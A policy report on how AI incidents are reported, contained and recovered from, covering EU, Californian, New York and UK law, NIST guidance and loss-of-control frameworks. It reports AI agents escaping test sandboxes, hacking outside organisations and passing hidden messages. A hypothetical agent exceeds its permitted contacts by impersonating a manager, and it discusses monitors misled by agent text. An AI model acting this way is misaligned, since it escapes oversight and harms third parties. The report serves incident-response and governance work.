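Dangerous knowledge, unlike most of what cyber thieves steal, cannot be made useless after it gets out. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, and a software flaw is much less useful to attackers once people install the patch, so responders can limit the harm without finding the thief. If an AI model gives someone a working method for growing a pathogen, the developer can close the gap in its safeguards to stop others from getting the method the same way, but the first person still has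 it. Responders then have to find that person before they use it, and prepare hospitals and vaccine makers in case the search fails.

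## Do severity scales and reporting rules catch AI incidents?

Responders can look for someone who got a dangerous recipe from an AI model only if they know the person exists. The model's developer often has the only record of the conversation, and most reporting rules written for AI do not require it to tell anyone until somebody has been hurt. The EU's NIS2 cyber rules are stricter because they also cover incidents that could cause serious damage but have not yet done so.

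### What the AI rules require

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The full wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act as amended in July.

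Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to report serious incidents. They must report as soon as they establish that the system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. Companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model mostly report to the European Commission's AI Office.

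Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating, the company must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That rule would have helped the regulator in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, who found that the developer had already updated the model.

The reporting duty has little effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 73, but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, no system is legally high-risk, so suppliers have nothing to report. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the later dates for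 the reporting duty itself.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

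Under the Code, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI learned this in July, nine days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This rule could reward developers for not looking for incidents, but the Code partly guards against that. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must check press reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report.

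The AI Act leaves a larger gap by excluding research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most of the later activity in OpenAI's July test came from an unreleased experimental model in a sandbox, so the break-in may well have fallen outside the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also covers models that a developer uses only internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out four kinds of "critical safety incident":

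- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

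A developer covered by California's statute has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised annual summary, which is too slow to warn other developers about a fault they may share.

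New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, a much shorter deadline than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state attorney general can enforce the law, but IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that private individuals cannot sue under it.

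| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
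| Code of Practice (voluntary) | As for Article 55 | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 |
| SB 53, California | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the urgent cases |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, under a law aligned with California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
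| NIS2 (cyber) | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification | National response team or authority |

The cyber deadline is the shortest for ordinary cases, but deadlines matter less than which incidents trigger a report. A late report can still be useful, but no report is made if the incident doesn't meet the definition.

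### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria of this sort catch real cases. They drew up their own set, borrowing from AI law and from the rules for epidemics, finance and nuclear accidents, and then took ten incidents through it. Each incident could end in one of three ways. "Escalate" means that it needs international coordination, "alert" that other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" that no international response is needed. Assessors ask these questions in order:

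1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
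5. What kind of harm did it do, and was the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale)?
6. Has it spread so that containing it takes several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a failure that could happen elsewhere?

Gomez and colleagues left intent off the list because responders rarely know it at the start, and because the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Omitting it suits AI incidents better than the NIS2 early warning, in which the victim must indicate whether it suspects a malicious act.

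| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored spies use Claude Code | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe once assessors grouped the images |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Little actual harm, but a serious near miss |
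| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Severe once assessors grouped the conversations |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation, but a warning of wider risk |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
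| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military uses are excluded |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | A linked group of incidents, with lasting harm across borders |
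| The Pravda network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | As for the influence campaigns |

The criteria worked best on incidents that began at a definite moment, did severe harm and had a clear link to AI. They were easiest to apply to the espionage case.

Gomez and colleagues scored the deepfake and chatbot cases at level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither case reached level 4 in any category under the severity scale's numerical descriptions. The scale had no good measure for distress, dependence or loss of dignity, and no way to combine scores across categories. Yet the paper reports that both cases passed the severity test after grouping, so the decision to escalate them seems to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

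The third criterion is meant to catch help with weapons before anyone is hurt, but assessors have to settle AI's role before they can apply it. The ricin plot was discarded at that first step because the evidence about the suspect's use of AI was thin, and early evidence in a real emergency will often be just as thin. The school shooting was discarded at the same step, although a company may have held information that could have saved lives.

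This trial is useful but small. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases, wrote the criteria and applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. None of the cases was a routine malfunction, so the trial cannot show how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The paper's criticism of existing laws is better supported, because it rests mainly on the laws' wording as of April 2026, which anyone can check.

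### How harm slips through

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause rules to miss harm. The most serious is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. A developer can see that its weights have been stolen or that a user has obtained a weapon recipe, but it cannot see the injuries that happen elsewhere. Yet SB 53 makes stolen weights reportable only after death or bodily injury. (Gomez and colleagues add property damage, but they cite the law's section on employee reports.) The deception trigger is the only one in SB 53 or the AI Act that they find clearly works without confirmed harm, though the Code's five-day rule for stolen weights partly does too.

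Health authorities must report even a single case of smallpox internationally, without waiting for more people to fall ill. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also defines incidents broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm".

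Rules can also miss harm by assessing each incident alone. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, avoids this by counting computer failures that are too small to report separately as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to share a root cause and together meet the reporting criteria. Suppose a fault in a bank's payment software locks out 30,000 clients four times, with different clients each time. No single failure reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000. The other thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and losses above €100,000.

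DORA requires each firm to add up its own incidents, which would not be enough to catch a fault in a widely used AI model. If a bank, a pharmacy and a school each suffered one odd mistake, none of them would have a second incident to add to it. Only the developer could add up all three, and if the fault affected several developers' models, somebody would need to combine their records. Gomez and colleagues accept that matching incidents across companies will be difficult.

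Some thresholds are impossible to apply in practice. To decide whether an AI system has infringed fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant EU obligation and work out how a breach of each would appear in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues cite a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both. They prefer DORA's approach of using several moderate thresholds that a firm can measure.

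The fourth pattern is treating a standing condition, such as the distress among ChatGPT users, as a single event. Such harm never stops, so Gomez and colleagues would respond to abnormal changes in it, as banks do with fraud. Investigators can also look for the cause of a sudden rise, such as a new model version or a feature released that week.

Their proposal would require a report after a spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold matters because a rule that responded only to change would miss harm that stayed high. But developers hold nearly all the data and have the least reason to set the threshold low.

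### An agent that writes to strangers

A hypothetical furniture maker in Poland uses an AI agent to chase late deliveries. The agent runs on an American developer's model and is allowed to email only three approved hauliers. One Friday night, it works out that the delays start at a port. Without being told to, it emails 40 organisations, including the port authority, a rail operator and a government ministry, claiming to be the company's logistics manager. Nobody loses money or data. The company finds out on Monday, when the port authority calls.

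Under cyber rules, the event hardly counts as an incident. Even if NIS2 covers the company, it has no significant incident to report, because nobody has compromised its data or services. American officials would probably place the event at the bottom of their severity scale. If the company's security policy restricts whom the agent may contact, the emails could count as an incident under NIST's definition, but that would not oblige a private company to tell anyone.

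The AI Act's reporting rules would not catch the emails either. Software that chases deliveries is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act, and the emails caused none of the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious. From December 2027, the rules might catch an incident involving an agent that screens job applicants. If the agent forwarded one applicant's file to a stranger, that single email could breach data protection obligations and so count as a serious incident.

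The model's developer probably has no duty to report either. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines only for serious incidents, not for near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. SB 53 requires a report only if there is injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer, and this agent misled a port authority. If the developer had been running the agent itself and the agent had hidden the emails from its monitoring, the case would come closer to meeting the deception condition. But that condition also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a few messages about lorries would hardly do.

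Gomez and colleagues' criteria would catch the case, but the result depends on what counts as a loss of developer control. If any uninstructed action counts, the emails need immediate international escalation, which is absurd. On a narrower reading, they reach the near-miss question and are classed as an alert, like the case of the coding agent that targeted the software maintainer. An alert seems about right, because the case doesn't need a meeting of ministers but other companies using the same model would want to know about it.

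The weekend's events would also count as a control incident under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA if the contact was significant enough. But the guidance is voluntary, so a hundred companies could have similar incidents without any authority learning of them.

### Weaknesses with no faulty line of code

Security researchers also report weaknesses before anyone has exploited them. Most software flaws that become public receive a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a patch, often 90 days, before publishing the details.

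This system can handle some AI flaws. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a specially written email. Microsoft could fix the product around the model, much as it would fix any other software.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for disclosing AI flaws, including the many that are patterns of behaviour. Researchers would file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith. A shared coordination service would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. The FLARE-AI platform already does some of this.

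Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder. The CVE system generally gives two flaws separate numbers if engineers can fix them independently. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining it to refuse one request can change its answers to many others. If three differently worded prompts produce the same dangerous answer, researchers could reasonably report one flaw or three.

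It is also hard to say when a behavioural flaw has been fixed. A prompt might defeat a model's safeguards in 30 attempts out of 100 before an update and in two out of 100 afterwards. A software patch normally removes a vulnerability from every machine that installs it, but this update has only made the failure rarer, and rewording the prompt might raise the failure rate again. A useful report would therefore need to include the number of attempts, and the developer would need to state what failure rate it considers acceptable.

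Publishing a flaw also has different effects for AI models than for ordinary software. When a software company announces a flaw, its customers learn that they need to install the patch. A developer that runs its model as an online service can update it for everyone, so its customers may have nothing to do, but rival developers still need the warning. For an open-weight model, publication may mainly help attackers, because old copies stay in use. If a prompt gets a model to produce a method for growing a pathogen, the safest approach might be to publish only a reference number for the flaw and share the prompt with a small group of developers and officials.

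## Can an AI system be contained and restored as a network can?

Most methods that cyber responders use to contain an intruder also work on an AI agent, provided the responders control the machines it runs on. Restoring an AI system is harder, because a misbehaving model may have no faulty part to replace and the previous version may misbehave in the same way.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that adapt the response cycle to AI agents. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

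The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) writes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they were thinking particularly of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The NSA (2026) still urges every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt the practices. A wholesaler, for example, could limit what its purchasing agent can access, but it could not check the developer's monitoring.

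The last two columns of the table compare each stage with ordinary cyber response.

| Stage | Practices | What cyber responders already do | What changes for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Restrict access, look for weaknesses, run drills | Single-use machines, limits on messages between agents, severity scores for control incidents |
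| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Keep logs, raise alerts, protect both from intruders | The monitor may itself be an AI model |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Preserve files and logs, isolate machines | Evidence includes prompts, outputs and tool calls, and a shutdown may affect every user of a model |
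| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Restore a clean copy and test it | There may be no clean copy of the model |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Report an attack on their own organisation | The reporting company's own agent may have done the harm |

### Preparing for agents that look for gaps

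Most of the first practice's ten technical measures come from existing cyber guidance. Eight refer to specific controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and a ninth cites SP 800-61. The tenth, which has no reference, is to give agents instructions that clearly set out the task and its limits. Servers don't need such instructions. An instruction not to submit forms to real organisations might have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which the model sent without having to get past any technical barrier. But an agent may ignore its instructions, so the other nine measures still matter.

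Some familiar measures have a new purpose. With single-use infrastructure, an agent works on machines that the operator destroys after the task. Cloud engineers already do this to keep their servers clean. The agencies also want to use it to prevent unauthorised coordination, since an agent cannot leave a message for the next one on a machine that no longer exists. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a shared server for weeks.

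Companies should also look for ways an agent could remain active after a clean-up, just as cyber responders search for hidden accounts and scheduled programs. They also have to watch for channels through which the agent could copy its own weights or run the model where nobody is monitoring it. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. A careless setting that might go unnoticed for years on an office network could therefore be exploited in the first test.

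Under the second practice, companies should set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. The agencies note that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. But they list severity scores among their areas for future work, so for now each company has to devise its own scale.

The agencies suggest basing the scores on what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. The American cyber scale ranks incidents by their consequences and has no equivalent measure of what an agent did without instruction. When OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of a server on 4 July and crashed it, the direct consequence was an outage at one company, but what the agents had done to cause it was much more worrying.

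The future work also covers red-teaming for critical systems, that is, attacking your own defences to find the gaps. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems do this before a company relies on a control. They would allow AI systems to do it only where an agent that strayed from its task could not harm critical systems. This is prudent, but it would prevent a power company from using AI, its best tool for finding gaps, on the systems where a gap would matter most.

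### Watching the agent, and checking the monitors

Security software traditionally monitors network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. Microsoft lists different signals for AI incidents: unusual patterns in a model's outputs, a jump in user complaints, a shift in content filter scores, or odd behaviour after an update. Many organisations do not collect these signals yet.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) adds two measures of readiness to the older, four-phase version of the NIST cycle. Observability is how well staff can follow an AI system's decisions, internal state and data in real time. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of its actions while it runs. Staff who can observe a system but not control it can only watch a problem unfold. If they cannot observe it, they are likely to shut down far more than necessary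 because they cannot tell which part is at fault.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also notes that many AI incidents are first detected as cyber incidents and are linked to the AI system only after later analysis. Cyber monitoring is therefore a reasonable place to start, though it would miss a case like the false tip.

AI systems do much of the monitoring of AI agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone. The Japanese institute is more optimistic and describes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and decide how to limit its effects.

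Companies can hardly avoid using AI to monitor this much data, so the fourth practice, checking the monitors, is one of the most important. Defenders know how to make it difficult for hackers to disable alarms and delete logs, but an AI monitor reads text the agent wrote, and that text might mislead it. A company could test a monitor by planting 200 staged violations among ordinary transcripts and counting how many it catches. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent or the monitor.

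Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. AI companies quickly tightened security around their tests after the summer's escapes, but these measures are of limited use if nobody notices when an agent has got past them.

### Evidence that may not repeat

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued in an abstract for NIST's May workshop that every phase of the response cycle needs rethinking when an attack targets a model or an agent. As evidence, for example, responders need the prompts, the model's outputs, any documents it retrieved and a record of each tool call the agent made, such as running a program, sending a message or making a payment.

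Companies may not have kept these records. Microsoft points out that AI systems often log very little, delete records early and anonymise what users type to protect privacy. These practices can make it hard to establish what a user saw. Microsoft advises companies to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, because it gets no easier under time pressure. If a company uses single-use machines, destroying each one after its task also destroys any evidence the company has not copied elsewhere.

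Even with complete records, investigators may be able to narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single cause. Harmful behaviour can arise from a combination of the training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's messages and the documents the model retrieved, and it may not recur when investigators try the same prompt again. Microsoft advises planning for this uncertainty instead of delaying the response until the cause is known. In the hospital case, by contrast, the handlers could close the supplier's account because they knew the intruders had used it.

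### Choosing what to switch off

Microsoft says responders should prioritize stopping the harm while they investigate. This is more urgent with AI because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person has reviewed one.

Take the pharmacy whose AI assistant accepts false claims of authority after an update. If customers can get prescriptions renewed by claiming to be doctors, the pharmacy has several ways to contain the problem:

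- It can remove the assistant's permission to approve renewals. The assistant can still answer questions, but pharmacists have to approve every request.
- It can block messages in which somebody claims to be a doctor, which would also block real doctors.
- It can restrict the assistant to established customers, which reduces the number of people who can exploit the fault.
- It can switch the assistant off.

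The model's developer can also return all its customers to the previous version or withdraw the model. Withdrawal protects pharmacies that have not noticed the fault, but it also takes the model away from everyone who was using it safely. A company isolating an infected server rarely has to consider people outside the company who depend on it.

Saul recommends preparing a containment decision tree that lists what a company can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the pharmacy, the answer is fairly clear. Removing one permission stops the dangerous approvals but gives the pharmacists some extra work. A company that had never mapped its assistant's permissions might switch everything off, or hesitate because that seemed its only option.

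The agencies want AI companies to write shutdown policies that set out when to take a model or test offline. They also want senior executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. They recommend software that automatically enforces planned responses and can quickly stop an agent. These recommendations are compatible if software or on-call staff can stop the agent and executives decide when to restart it. Letting an agent run until an executive had read a briefing would be far too slow. People in Britain disagree about whether a government should also be able to order a shutdown.

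### Fixing a model without a patch

Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, responders block inputs known to cause harm, add filters and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the measures to thousands of related items, largely using automated tools. They then fix the source of the problem, for example by improving the filters or changing the model. Lists of blocked inputs help at first but become less effective as people find new wordings.

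The last stage depends on the cause. If someone has planted a false document in the pharmacy's database, staff can delete it much as they would delete malware. If someone has poisoned the training data, deleting the bad examples is not enough, because the model has already learned from them. The developer may have to return to a version from before the poisoning and retrain it on clean data.

Restoring an AI system is harder still if the unwanted behaviour came from the developer's own training rather than from tampering. The developer then has to work out what to train differently, and the new training may change behaviour that was fine before. Shutting down OpenAI's experimental model, for example, contained its behaviour but did not correct it. Training the model to be less persistent might have made it safer but also worse at difficult problems.

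A developer can quickly recall a model from its own service, but may need much longer to produce a replacement. Car makers, by contrast, usually know how to fix the faulty part but have to get millions of owners to bring their cars in.

### When the old version shares the fault

The agencies list "clean recovery baselines" among the ordinary preparations for a cyber incident. These still work for the servers an agent runs on. But a model's backup is an exact copy of its weights, so restoring it also restores any fault in those weights.

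Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if an update caused the fault or made it worse. The pharmacy's previous assistant might have accepted a false claim to be a doctor once in 5,000 attempts instead of once in 50, without anyone noticing. Going back would reduce the harm, which may be enough for a weekend, but it would not remove the fault. The older version may also lack safety improvements that the developer has made since.

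Under Recover, the agencies list only one practice: verifying and strengthening the containment around agents before they resume activity. It does not require anyone to fix the agents first. This is realistic, because an agent may well come back unchanged, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its server in July.

Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage of a repair, because a rare fault can go undetected in hundreds of test runs. If the pharmacy's corrected assistant still wrongly approved one request in 10,000, a chain of pharmacies that handles 2,000 such requests a day would get a wrong approval about every five days. Pharmacists would have to keep checking a sample of real approvals for weeks while customers relied on the service.

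### Telling people outside the company

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In a control incident, the reporting company's own agent may have done the damage, and the victim may not know about it yet.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This concern is fair because the practices are voluntary and written mainly for the companies that run the agents, so a victim cannot insist that anyone follow them. One of the practices would help victims directly by having companies set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents, which would at least give the police or a port authority somewhere to call.

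Responsibilities are also unclear when the developer and the operator are different companies. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, aligns its guidance with SP 800-61 and treats the responsibilities of providers and their customers as a separate subject. In November, NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until NIST clarifies them, the pharmacy would be wise to agree in its contract who can roll the model back and who has to keep the logs.

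NIST plans to update SP 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses changes for incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target. NIST is separately exploring new resources for model developers, who are more likely to need help with incidents their own models cause.

### Loss of control

All these measures depend on somebody still being able to stop the AI system without unacceptable losses. Somani and colleagues studied cases where this might not be possible and found gaps at several stages of the response. Experts disagree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and on the best warning signs. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential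 but may not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

In July 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, Somani and colleagues recommended clear escalation procedures, regular exercises and fast, flexible containment measures. The October practices partly meet these recommendations within companies, but without agreed severity scores, two companies could still respond very differently to the same event.

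*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals only with catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, and only prevention beforehand is useful. If it is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

An accidental loss of control comes from interactions between systems. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such cases, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. They work because breaking the connection between the systems stops the process.

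In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, each requiring authorisation. The table shows examples of both approaches at three levels of severity.

| Class | Circuit-breakers (accidental) | Escalation (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of selected systems, use of other AI systems against the one out of control |
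| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency controls on computing | Shutdown or separation of networks, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome |

Responders must first contain the threat, then remove it before they relax containment. If they reconnected a network while dormant copies of the AI system remained on other devices, they would have to contain the system again. The hospital's handlers searched for hidden ways back in for the same reason. Gruetzemacher warns, though, that an AI system could also resist removal by deceiving or persuading people, which malware cannot do.

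The framework leaves out detection and verification, a serious gap because responders cannot choose between circuit-breakers and escalation until they know whether the AI system is working against them. Gruetzemacher says the response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker, which trips at a set limit whatever the cause, but much less convincing for the most drastic steps, where a wrong diagnosis could shut down power stations needlessly.

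Gruetzemacher's case for resilience is stronger. Food reserves, medicine supplies and backup power would reduce the damage from a shutdown, and leaders who know the country can cope are more likely to order one in time. These investments would also help in an ordinary blackout, so they would not be wasted if no AI system ever got out of control.

### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can carry out much of the response cycle for an open-weight model, because the developer has no control over the copies that people have downloaded. A platform that hosts the model can delete the files, but this only prevents new downloads from that platform. The developer can publish a corrected version, but criminals will ignore it even if careful operators install it. Incidents are also harder to detect, as Somani and colleagues note, because people can use and modify the model with little oversight.

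For a well-meaning operator, however, an open-weight model can be easier to contain than an online service. A pharmacy that runs its own copy can stop it without asking anyone, keep the earlier versions and give investigators the exact weights that produced the fault. No developer can change the model before the investigators arrive. But the pharmacy would probably need outside help to retrain it.

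If the user is hostile, responders have to work on the machines running the model or on its targets. A cloud provider can close the user's account, the police can seize computers, and potential victims can fix the weaknesses that the model exploits. Gruetzemacher's more drastic measures would also work on open-weight models, because they cut off computing, networks or power without relying on the developer. But no government would disconnect a region to stop one fraudster with a downloaded model. In most such cases the response would be ordinary cyber defence and police work, which would have to begin again for each new victim.

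## What have Britain and the United States decided?

Britain is bringing some AI incidents under a cyber security law, though ministers still have to write most of the detail. The United States has mainly added AI to its existing cyber guidance, which private companies don't have to follow. Both countries have fairly clear arrangements for an AI incident that is also a cyber incident. It is much less clear who would take charge of an AI incident in which every computer is working normally.

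### A bill that predates the break-ins

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It began as ordinary cyber legislation, intended to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. These are the UK's only cross-sector cyber regulations, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents, much as NIS2 does in the EU.

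The Bill covers more organisations. A minister told the Lords, according to Westminster Brief, that it would regulate data centres above certain thresholds, companies that manage large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances, and medium-sized and large firms that provide services such as remote IT support. AI developers are not on that list. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment that Baroness Kidron tabled in August to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included large language models and chatbots. If the definition excludes them, a developer could supply the model behind a hospital's AI assistant with no duty under these rules to report a fault in it.

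The Bill also left out much of the economy when MPs debated it in June. A Liberal Democrat MP objected that it did not cover manufacturing, retail or local councils, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The MP cited the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the car maker and its suppliers an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. An AI agent that halted a car factory could do as much damage, and that version of the Bill would not have required the factory's owner to report it.

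### The argument over a shutdown power

In *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed regulations that would give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems in them, so that ministers could order a shutdown in an emergency. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

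Before ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of at least one relevant network or information system.
2. An AI system in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

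The amendment would have required data-centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line open to ministers and taking part in regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. An operator that broke these rules would have committed an offence, and officials could then have closed its premises or turned off its systems themselves. The operator could have challenged such action in the High Court. Parliament would have received a report within seven days of any shutdown order.

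The preparation was the most useful part of the proposal. The legal power to shut down a data centre is of little use to a minister who has no number to call at night. In a study of the AI Incident Database, Perez found hundreds of cases in which someone could have stopped a harmful system if anyone had prepared for it beforehand.

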